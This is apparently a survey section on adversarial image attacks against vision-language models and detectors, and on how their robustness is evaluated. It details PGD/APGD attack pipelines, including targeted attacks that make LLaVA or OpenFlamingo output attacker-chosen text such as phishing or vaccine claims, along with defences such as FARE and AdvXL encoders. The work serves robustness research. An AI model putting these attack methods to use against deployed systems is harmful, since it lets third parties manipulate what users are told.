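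An evaluator can also use a language model as a judge, asking it whether a caption agrees with the references or conveys the attacker's message in other words. A good judge should reject the caption with the bear and accept the one with the puppy. It could also count "after a vaccination" as a successful targeted attack. But the results depend on the model and its instructions, so evidence that one judge matches human judgments doesn't show that another will. A judge that is given the attacked image could also be fooled in the same way as CLIPScore. Evaluators can reduce these risks by giving the judge only text and having people label a sample of the attacked captions, including some with only one wrong word.

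## Attacks on captioning and question-answering models

A vision-language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the image and the text so far. An attacker with the weights can compute how each colour value in the image affects those probabilities. The attacker can therefore use much the same method as for a classifier, choosing a loss and then running PGD or APGD within the perturbation budget.

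Attacks of this kind are older than today's models. Show-and-Fool (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) attacked captioning models that used a convolutional network to encode the image and a recurrent network to generate the caption. The attacker chose either a complete target caption or a few keywords that the caption had to contain.

### Making a caption less likely, or more likely

The untargeted attack that Schlarmann and Hein use takes one human caption of the image and makes it less likely:

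maximise −Σ log p(y_l | y_1 … y_(l−1), x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

y_l is the l-th token of the caption, and the sum runs over all its tokens. Suppose the caption is "a dog runs" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The caption has a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.71. If the attack cuts the probability of "dog" to 0.05 and changes nothing else, the loss rises to 4.02.

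Each probability is calculated as if the model had already written the true earlier words. The 0.4 is the probability of "runs" after "a dog", even if the attacked model would have written "a pizza" instead. The attack therefore needs less computation, because it can compute the whole loss in one pass without generating any text. But the loss is only loosely related to what the model will write. It also rises if the model switches from "dog" to "puppy", even though the caption is still correct.

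The targeted attack replaces the true caption with text the attacker chooses and minimises the same sum. This is harder than the untargeted attack, where one wrong word can spoil the caption, because the model must pick every token in order to produce the exact target.

### OpenFlamingo

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein tested both attacks on OpenFlamingo, an open 9-billion-parameter model that joins a CLIP vision encoder to a language model. The table gives their untargeted results after 500 steps of APGD on 1,000 examples per dataset. VizWiz is another question-answering dataset.

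| Dataset and score | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k, CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA, accuracy | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz, accuracy | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

A perturbation of 1/255 is hardly visible, yet it led the model to caption a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, the model's COCO score is lower than the score of about 3 that human captions get when they are shuffled between images.

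The number of steps has a large effect. These are results for 100 COCO images at 1/255:

| APGD steps | CIDEr, untargeted | Success rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

An evaluator who stopped at ten steps would have reported a CIDEr score five times as high as after 5,000 steps and concluded that targeted attacks never work. Neither column has levelled off by the last row, so the 500-step results probably still overstate the model's robustness. CIDEr also depends on the sample. At 500 steps and the same budget, it was 15.72 on these 100 images and 9.59 on the larger set.

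Longer targets are harder to produce. With a perturbation limit of 1/255 and 500 attack steps, the model output "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of images, but the eight-word sentence about side effects after vaccination for only 4%. At a limit of 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 83.8%.

OpenFlamingo can also take example images with captions before the image it has to describe. Four examples raised its CIDEr score on clean images to 94.56 but gave almost no protection. The score fell to 11.30 when the attacker altered only the final image, by at most 1/255. Examples can also help the attacker. With four examples, the password attack succeeded on 53.2% of images when the attacker altered only the final image, and on 86% when the attacker could also alter the examples.

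### A stronger attack that uses several captions

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, built a pipeline around the earlier attack. On COCO it goes as follows:

1. Take 500 random images, each with its five human captions.
2. Run 100 steps of APGD against one of the captions, at half precision (16-bit numbers, which are fast but coarse).
3. Let the model caption the altered image. If the caption's CIDEr is below 10, count the image as broken and stop attacking it.
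4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the surviving images with each of the other captions.
5. Attack whatever is left once more at single precision (32-bit numbers), using the human caption that led to the lowest score and starting from the perturbation found for it.

The threshold of 10 is less than a tenth of LLaVA's score on clean COCO images. Most of the heavy computation therefore goes to the images whose scores take longest to fall below the threshold.

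Schlarmann and colleagues compared this ensemble with the earlier single attack on 200 COCO images, using OpenFlamingo at ε = 4/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, CIDEr was 2.9 under the single attack and 1.1 under the ensemble, so either attack was enough to show that the model was not robust. With an encoder trained to resist attacks, CIDEr was 55.6 under the single attack and 21.7 under the ensemble. The ensemble was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average, compared with just over five hours for the single attack.

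The weaker attack was thus adequate for evaluating the undefended model but badly overestimated the robustness of the defended one. This may be partly because captions can be paraphrased. A robust model pushed away from one correct caption may produce another, which the ensemble then also targets.

### TeCoA and FARE

Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the model trains. A developer can therefore make the encoder robust once and swap it into several models. TeCoA (2023) and FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP*, both make the encoder robust with a short round of adversarial training.

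TeCoA treats CLIP as a classifier. CLIP turns the image into a vector φ(x) and a text such as "A photo of a cat" into a vector ψ(t), and the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image is the answer. TeCoA trains the encoder so that an attacked ImageNet photograph still matches the text for its class:

minimise over φ the average of [ max cross-entropy( y, cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_1)) … cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_1000)) ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

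FARE uses no labels or texts. It trains the new encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder, φ_original, gives the clean one:

minimise over φ the average of [ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with TeCoA. First, it fits the encoder to the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may distort how the encoder represents everything else. Second, its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. If training tripled the length of every image vector, the loss would not change, but the language model would receive image vectors three times as long as those it was trained on.

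On clean ImageNet images, the mean squared distance from the original CLIP encoder's vectors was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, both trained at ε = 4/255. Under attack at ε = 4/255, the distances rose to 335.0 and 81.9, compared with 903.8 for the original CLIP encoder.

Both encoders were trained for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten steps of PGD per batch. This training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The next table gives COCO CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. The number after each encoder's name is the largest perturbation allowed in its training, in units of 1/255.

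| Encoder | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

FARE beats TeCoA in every column at the same training budget, though the order is not the same on every dataset. FARE-4 still loses 60% of its clean score at 4/255. (The clean scores cover all available images and the attacked ones only 500, so the percentage is approximate.)

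Robustness to targeted attacks looks much better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps of APGD. The attack on LLaVA with the ordinary encoder succeeded every time, even at 2/255, where an attack with 500 steps had succeeded only 59.3% of the time. With FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, it never succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. With the encoders trained at 2/255, it succeeded in 2% to 3.3% of attempts at 4/255.

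They conclude from this that a third party can no longer take control of a user's model with a manipulated image that looks normal. That claim is broader than the evidence, which consists of 150 attempts per setting with one attack. A failed targeted attack also doesn't mean the caption was right. Malik and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with three target texts and found that attacks on LLaVA with a FARE encoder largely succeed at 8/255, although people are more likely to notice a change of that size.

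### Three scores for FARE at the same budget

Malik and colleagues report a COCO CIDEr score of 67.22 for LLaVA with FARE-4 at ε = 4/255, while *Robust CLIP* reports 40.9. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a third figure in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. All three papers use LLaVA-1.5-7B and train FARE at 4/255.

| | Schlarmann and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
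|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to train FARE | ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | COCO | ImageNet, at 336 × 336 pixels |
| Attack | Several captions at half precision, then single precision | Half precision, then single precision | One caption, half precision only |
| COCO images attacked | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Clean CIDEr | 102.4 | 107.8 | 108.69 |
| CIDEr at 4/255 | 40.9 | 45.2 | 67.22 |

The attack is probably the main cause of the gap between 67.22 and 40.9, although the encoder and the sample also differ. The FARE models of Wang and colleagues and of Malik and colleagues have nearly the same clean score, but their scores under attack differ by 22 points, and the lower one comes from the two-stage attack. In *Robust CLIP*'s own comparison on OpenFlamingo, switching from the single attack to the ensemble lowered FARE's score by 34 points, which is more than the 26-point gap between 67.22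 and 40.9.

Malik and colleagues' results at 8/255 also depend on the attack. FARE scores 48.55 in the unstarred column, which uses the same single 100-step attack as at 4/255, and 17.91 in the starred column, which uses the ensemble. A reader who missed the star could conclude that FARE does better at 8/255 in this study than at 4/255 in *Robust CLIP*.

The size of each remaining effect is unknown because Malik and colleagues' main table has no starred column at 4/255. Malik and colleagues also warn that retraining FARE at the larger image size may have changed its results. The 67.22 is best read as a score under a weak attack.

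Wang and colleagues' own method, DAFT, adds human captions to FARE's training. Its loss adds a second term to half of FARE's loss. This term is zero only if the attacked image's cosine similarity to its own caption is at least 0.2 higher than its similarity to any other caption in the batch. On COCO at 4/255, DAFT scored 48.1 and FARE 45.2. Training on COCO captions may explain part of DAFT's lead, but DAFT also scored higher on Flickr30k, 17.3 to 16.1. The gain is small compared with the differences between attacks.

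### Encoders that were robust from the start

FARE's vectors have to stay close to the original CLIP vectors, or the language model can't use them. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust FARE can become. They instead trained LLaVA with encoders that had been trained on attacked images from the start.

The most successful models come from the AdvXL family. AdvXL-H was adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images with text, then on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H went through only the first stage of this training. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

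| Encoder | Clean | 4/255, single attack | 8/255, single attack | 8/255, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE-4 | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 92.06 | 70.91 | 43.90 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

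AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as the encoder in the first two rows. Under the ensemble, it scores about three times as high as FARE-4 and leads it by an average of 28.5 points across COCO and Flickr30k. On clean images, it almost matches ordinary CLIP.

The extra ImageNet stage seems to hurt captioning. AdvXL-H is worse than AdvXLCLIP-H in every column, and the network trained on ImageNet alone is worse than FARE. An encoder trained to distinguish only 1,000 classes may discard details needed for captioning.

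These gains required far more computation than FARE because they relied on adversarial training on a web-scale dataset. LLaVA also had to be trained to use the new encoder, whereas FARE's encoder can be added to a finished model without retraining it. The comparison shows that the full method works better, but it doesn't separate the benefit of more robust pre-training from that of not having to match CLIP's original vectors.

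Malik and colleagues then adversarially trained LLaVA itself, using three-step PGD at 4/255 and keeping the encoder's weights fixed. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the COCO score under the attack ensemble rose from 53.14 to 56.16, while the clean score fell from 120.31 to 112.79. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training reduced average clean CIDEr over the two captioning sets from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the ensemble was zero.

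They call this counter-intuitive, but a possible reason is that the fixed encoder turns an attacked image into a vector with little trace of the original scene, leaving the language model without the information it needs to recover the right caption. Letting the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder change during this training didn't help either, and lowered the average ensemble score from 43.5 to 35.1.

The study also re-tested a defence that changes only the prompt, for example by warning the model that the image may have been altered. Earlier work had found that this helps undefended models, but had tested it against only a single APGD attack. Malik and colleagues found only marginal gains against the ensemble of attacks.

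Adding random noise to the image before the model sees it worked much better. It brought LLaVA with an ordinary encoder up to roughly the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged its gradient over noisy copies. However, the paper acknowledges that the protection doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so these scores aren't directly comparable to the white-box results in the table.

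### Transfer attacks

The attacks described so far use the target model's weights. AttackVLM (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known protocol for attackers without access to them. It pairs photographs from ImageNet's validation set with target captions from COCO, so the image and caption are usually unrelated.

The attacker first uses an image generator to turn the target caption into a picture. They then alter the photograph, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, until a surrogate CLIP encoder gives it nearly the same vector as the generated picture, and show the altered photograph to other vision-language models. An attacker who can send many queries can also use the models' replies to refine the perturbation.

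The score is the similarity between the reply and the target caption, measured by CLIP's text encoder. Unlike the exact match that Schlarmann and Hein use, this gives credit for a reply that conveys the target in other words. But unrelated sentences also have some similarity, so the score means little unless it is compared with the score for the reply to the unaltered photograph.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran a simpler, untargeted test. They attacked OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, both with ordinary CLIP encoders, on COCO images at 4/255, then tested each model on the images made to attack the other. The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores with three encoders.

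| Where the attacker computed the images | CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | 25.5 | 115.9 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | 3.1 | 115.5 | 105.3 |
| LLaVA with the encoder under test | 3.1 | 31.0 | 40.9 |

The first row shows that an attack can transfer between models with different language models. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also connect to the encoder differently, but images made on OpenFlamingo still reduced LLaVA's CIDEr from 115.5 to 25.5. Images made on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. Schlarmann and colleagues infer that closed models are at risk too. That follows only if the closed model uses the same encoder or a closely related one, because the two models in this test share an encoder.

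FARE-2 appears unaffected in the first two rows, where it scores above its clean average of 109.9, presumably because the 500 images are easier than the full set. Its score falls to 31.0 when the attacker uses the defended model's own weights. FARE-2 also scores higher than FARE-4 in the transfer test but lower in the white-box test.

### Question answering: VQAv2 and OK-VQA

VQAv2 asks questions about COCO images, such as what colour a car is. OK-VQA does the same with questions that need outside knowledge. The usual score compares the model's answer with ten human answers:

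accuracy = min( number of people who gave the answer / 3, 1 )

Suppose six people answered "red", two "maroon" and two "brown". A model that answers "red" scores 1, and one that answers "maroon" scores 2/3. (The official version averages over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which gives "maroon" 0.6.)

An attack that only makes "red" less likely could move the model to "maroon", which would still earn most of the credit. The ensemble in *Robust CLIP* deals with this by attacking the five most common answers in turn, stopping only when accuracy on the question is zero. It then tries to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word", which people rarely give.

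In VizWiz, some of the ten people who answered a question often wrote "unanswerable" while others answered correctly. Schlarmann and Hein therefore attacked a proper answer unless more than half had written "unanswerable". A model that outputs "unanswerable" under attack can still earn points on a question with such mixed answers.

The table shows how Malik and colleagues' models did at 8/255. The last row is AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial training of LLaVA.

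| Encoder | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 single | VQAv2 ensemble | OK-VQA clean | OK-VQA single | OK-VQA ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.46% | 26.34% | 0% | 56.32% | 8.12% | 0% |
| FARE-4 | 67.10% | 35.72% | 19.12% | 52.40% | 22.92% | 8.08% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.38% | 45.26% | 37.60% | 53.80% | 35.40% | 26.60% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA also trained | 67.64% | 46.54% | 42.78% | 52.72% | 37.20% | 31.44% |

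The attack ensemble shows that the undefended model has no robustness on VQAv2, although it seems to keep a third of its accuracy under the single attack. The single-attack scores were already suspect because doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 reduced accuracy only from 28.40% to 26.34%. This suggests that the attack's strength, rather than the budget, limited the drop.

Adversarial training of LLaVA helps more with question answering than it did with captions. It adds about five points on each dataset under the ensemble. At 4/255, Wang and colleagues report 34.5% on VQAv2 and 27.9% on OK-VQA for DAFT, compared with 33.0% and 26.0% for their version of FARE. Their two-stage attack reduced the undefended model to 1.5% and 0.1%.

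### Object questions: POPE

POPE asks yes-or-no questions about COCO validation images, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" It measures hallucination, the tendency to report objects that aren't there. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall with "yes" as the positive answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that it answers "yes". Half of POPE's questions are about present objects and half are about absent ones, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.67, which most papers report as 67.

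One of POPE's three sets of questions is called "adversarial" because the absent objects it asks about often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The images themselves are unaltered. If a photograph shows a plate, a question about a missing fork is harder than one about a missing elephant. Of the other two sets, one uses absent objects picked at random, and the other uses absent objects that are most common in COCO.

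Robustness papers mostly use POPE on clean images to check for side effects of a defence. Schlarmann and colleagues found a mean F1 of 84.5 for LLaVA with the ordinary encoder, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Always answering "yes" would score only about five points lower than TeCoA-4. In 2026, Malik and colleagues reported 86.35 for undefended CLIP, 77.06 for FARE-4 and 84.80 for their adversarially trained LLaVA. They write that their training improves the model's grasp of what is in the image, which is true compared with FARE-4, but the undefended model still scores slightly higher.

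None of these scores measures resistance to an attack. To measure it, an evaluator would ask the same questions about altered images, and would have to decide whether the attacker may compute a new perturbation for each question. POPE has several questions about each photograph, and finding a single perturbation that spoils all the answers is harder than finding a separate one for each.

### Image–text retrieval

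Retrieval papers score a model's ranking of the captions or images in the pool by recall at K:

R@K = searches with a correct match among the top K results / all searches

COCO has five captions per image, so a search that starts from an image succeeds if any of the five makes the top K, while a search that starts from a caption has only one correct image. With a pool of 1,000 images and their 5,000 captions, random ranking gives an R@1 of 0.1% in both directions, and an R@10 of 1% for searches that start from a caption. As with CIDEr, the floor for recall depends on the test set, and a larger pool lowers both the floor and the clean score. The attack on CLIP's caption ranking described under "Scoring captions under attack" brought R@1 close to zero for searches that start from a COCO image.

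Benchmarks for searches that start from a caption must also specify whether the attacker alters only the correct image or every image in the pool. An altered correct image competes with clean ones in the first case, but altering the whole pool also moves the competitors' vectors, which may change the ranking in a different way. Recall counts only the image paired with the caption as correct. Many COCO photographs show a man on a surfboard, and a search that returns a different surfer counts as a failure even if the caption fits him. Some R@1 errors are therefore harmless, both before and after an attack.

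## Perturbation size, image size and resizing

RobustBench attacks ImageNet classifiers at ε = 4/255, and researchers often use the same limit for COCO detectors and vision-language models. But ε limits each colour value separately, so the total change an attacker can make depends on how many values the image has. Researchers also apply ε at different stages of image processing, and a later stage such as resizing can undo much of an attack.

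### From ℓ∞ to ℓ2

A colour image of height H and width W has 3HW values. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the square of each change is at most ε². The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √(3HW · ε²) = ε√(3HW)

The table gives this limit at ε = 4/255, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image size | Colour values | Largest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, common for ImageNet classifiers | 150,528 | 6.1 |
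| 640 × 480, a typical COCO photograph | 921,600 | 15.1 |
| 800 × 1333, common for COCO detectors | 3,199,200 | 28.1 |

An attacker reaches the limit only by changing every value by the full ε, and real attacks usually stay below it. For example, Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG, with a budget of 0.031, changed values by about 0.017 on average.

At the same ε, an attacker on the detector controls 21 times as many values as an attacker on the classifier, and the largest ℓ2 change is 4.6 times as big. Fixing the ℓ2 size instead allows less change per value in larger images. A budget of 2, which is common on ImageNet, allows a uniform change of 1.3/255 per value at 224 × 224 but only 0.3/255 at 800 × 1333.

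Enlarging an image can increase the largest allowed ℓ2 change without making the image easier to attack. Suppose someone copies each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and the classifier first averages each block. The largest ℓ2 change doubles, but the attacker gains nothing, because the average of four changes of at most ε is also at most ε. The ℓ2 distances between different photographs also double.

Real networks do not start by averaging out the extra pixels in a larger image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many common architectures, the effect of a small ℓ∞ change on the loss grows with the square root of the number of input values. By that rule, the 800 × 1333 input would be 4.6 times as sensitive as the 224 × 224 one. But the proof covers only untrained networks with random weights.

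### Experiments with the same images at several sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square and trained a separate classifier at each size. They looked for the smallest change that fooled the classifier on each image, rather than setting a fixed limit on the change. They reported the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool the classifier on 90% of the images. The table converts their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of 30 kinds of food. The typical change in the table is the root mean square.

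| Image size | Typical change per value | Total ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| 128 × 128 | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
| 256 × 256 | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

The larger images were easier to attack under a limit on the change to each value, but harder under a limit on the total ℓ2 change. From the smallest size to the largest, the ℓ2 change the attacker needed grew by a factor of about 2.6, while the largest ℓ2 change that a per-value limit of ε allows, ε√(3HW), grows by a factor of 6.25.

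The effect was stronger on a set of AI-generated pictures, where the classifier had to identify which of ten generators made each one. An undefended ResNet-50 became easier to attack on these pictures by both measures, and the total ℓ2 change fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues. Targeted attacks also became easier at larger sizes.

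Some theorems state that adversarial examples are unavoidable when images have enough pixel values, but they assume that the images of each class are spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a volume that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. With their estimates, one theorem's lower bound on the probability of finding an adversarial example fell below zero, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. They leave open whether the trend in their experiments comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

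At a fixed ε, testing a model on larger images can improve its robustness score. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran AutoAttack at several test image sizes on a ConvNeXt-B trained only on 224 × 224 images.

| Budget | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
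| 8/255 | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

The model classifies clean images better at a somewhat larger size, but with ε fixed, a larger image also gives the attacker more pixels to change. At 4/255, the model keeps about 74% of its correct answers under attack at both 224 and 288 pixels, so its gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, the share it keeps falls from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320. Because RobustBench fixes ε whatever the input size, a developer could gain about a percentage point of robust accuracy at 4/255 by enlarging the test images to 256 pixels.

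Results from other experiments are also mixed. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels, and the larger sizes were more vulnerable. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) tested ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels with defences that clean up the image. Larger images were more robust at small ε but lost accuracy faster as ε grew. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), robustness generally fell as the input grew, but most attacks also did more damage when the input was very small.

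Larger inputs therefore often, but not always, tolerate less change per value, and the size of the effect depends on the task. All of these experiments used classifiers, so they don't provide a factor for converting an ImageNet result at 4/255 into a COCO detection result.

### Where papers apply ε

Two papers can report the same ε and still allow different changes to the image. The main differences are:

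- **Scale.** AFOG's budget of 0.031 is on a scale from 0 to 1 and means about 8 colour levels out of 255. EBAD's budget of 30 means 30 levels.
- **Normalisation.** Many networks subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation, typically about 0.225 for ImageNet. If the attack code applies 4/255 after this step, the original colour value moves by only about 0.9/255.
- **Resizing.** RobustBench's attacks alter the image after resizing and cropping. Someone who sends a photograph to a deployed system alters it before those steps.
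- **Steps.** Because ε limits the total change in EBAD but only each step in CAA, the same setting gives very different results. Winter and colleagues set both to 10 and measured a largest change of 10 for EBAD and an average largest change of 43.5 for CAA.
- **Norm.** PhantomSponges, which adds false objects, uses ε to control the ℓ2 size of the perturbation.

The largest change to an image may also differ from the ε setting for less obvious reasons. For example, OSFD with ε set to 5 produced a largest change of 7. The safest practice is to compare the final image with the original and report the measured change along with ε.

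Even the measured ℓ2 size can be unclear. Yahn and colleagues report an ℓ2 change of 0.032 for AFOG on DETR and an average change of 0.017 per value. On a 640 × 480 image, that average would imply an ℓ2 norm of at least 16, so the 0.032 must be on a different scale.

### SSIM and LPIPS

ε is also a poor guide to what people notice. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two images, and gives 1 if they are identical. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained network such as AlexNet and measures the distance between the network's internal features. Identical images have a distance of 0. Earlier research found that distances between such features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel-based measures do.

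Winter and colleagues measured the attacks in their detection benchmark on PASCAL VOC photographs. The measurements are averages on the 0–255 scale, and those for OSFD and PhantomSponges were computed on YOLOv3.

| Attack | ε setting | Measured ℓ∞ | Measured ℓ2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
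| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

OSFD has the smallest ℓ∞ change, but its LPIPS distance (0.19 in the paper's text) is nearly twice that of EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ does not reflect what people see and that ℓ2 follows LPIPS more closely. In the table, the ℓ2 and LPIPS rankings differ in one place, where PhantomSponges has a larger ℓ2 change than CAA at ε = 30 but a smaller LPIPS distance.

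The OSFD comparison has a flaw. OSFD resizes images during the attack, and Winter and colleagues measured its ℓ∞ change at the attack's image size but resized the images back before measuring ℓ2, SSIM and LPIPS. PASCAL VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on each side, so a change of at most 7 levels per value can't have an ℓ2 size above 7 × √(3 × 500 × 500), or about 6,060. The measured average is 8,256. The excess probably comes from the resizing, which blurs even an unattacked photograph. Blur may also account for some of OSFD's LPIPS distance. Resizing clean photographs to the attack's size and back would show how much.

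LPIPS has other limits:

- An average hides large differences between images. CAA at ε = 30 has a standard deviation of 0.13 around its mean of 0.31.
- There is no established threshold for visibility. Winter and colleagues found changes hard to see below about 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3, but they say that setting a threshold would need a proper study.
- LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find changes that people notice and the network does not.

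SSIM and ℓ∞ can also rank attacks in opposite orders. In Yahn and colleagues' comparison on Faster R-CNN, an older attack called RAP has a largest change of 0.082 and an SSIM of 0.994, while TOG has a largest change of 0.031 and an SSIM of 0.862. RAP changes some values a lot but leaves nearly half of the pixels unchanged. Yahn and colleagues describe AFOG as less perceptible than its rivals, but its SSIM is lower than TOG's on all three convolutional detectors they tested.

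### Resizing an attacked image

DETR normally enlarges a photograph before detecting objects. AFOG computes its changes on the enlarged image, so an attacker who wants to deliver the result as an ordinary photograph has to shrink it. Winter and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation limit of 30 levels.

| Image given to DETR | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 80.3 |
| Attacked, at the size used by AFOG | 13.23 |
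| Attacked, then resized to the original dimensions | 66.56 |

The attack lowers DETR's score by 67 points at the first image size but by only 14 after resizing, even though the perturbation limit is nearly four times the one in the AFOG paper.

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring values, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If an attack changes four neighbouring values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, their average doesn't change. If it changes all four by +8, the average moves by 8. Shrinking therefore removes fine patterns but keeps coarse ones, and an attack that doesn't account for resizing isn't designed to favour coarse patterns.

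Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their main benchmark because of this result. That is reasonable for a benchmark about transfer, but the result doesn't show that resizing protects DETR. Each value in a resized image is a weighted average of values in the original, so an attacker can compute gradients through the resizing and alter the original photograph directly.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) compared attacks made before and after images were enlarged, using a Vision Transformer that had to detect images from unfamiliar classes. The photographs were 32 × 32 pixels, and the network needed them enlarged to as much as 384 × 384. The small images were harder to attack than the enlarged ones, even when the attack computed gradients through the enlargement. An attacker who alters a 32 × 32 image controls 3,072 values, compared with 442,368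 in the largest version, so resizing can provide some real protection.

### Rounding and JPEG compression

Attack code usually works with fractional colour values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Saving the image rounds a change of 0.4 levels to 0 and a change of 0.6 to 1. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, so it has little effect on an attack that changes most values by several levels.

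Rounding matters more for the smallest perturbations. On the 400-pixel food photographs, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed a typical change of only 0.33 levels to fool an undefended ResNet-50. If the attack spread that change evenly, rounding would restore the original photograph exactly. To save an attack with the same mean squared change, an attacker would have to alter about one value in nine by a whole level and leave the rest unchanged. The same applies to an ℓ2 budget of 2 on an 800 × 1333 image, which comes to 0.29 levels per value.

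JPEG compression can remove part of a perturbation by discarding image detail. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds fine patterns most heavily because people notice them least.

The benefit varies a lot. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the food photographs to compare ResNet-50s with no defence, with JPEG compression and with adversarial training. The table gives the typical change, in colour levels, that the attack needed.

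| Image size | No defence | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 4.5 |
| 400 × 400 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1.9 |

JPEG compression helped slightly at the smaller size and not at all at the larger one. It worked much better on the 400-pixel AI-generated pictures, where a CLIP-based classifier that used it was the most robust of 16 models. Like robust accuracy, all these figures are upper limits.

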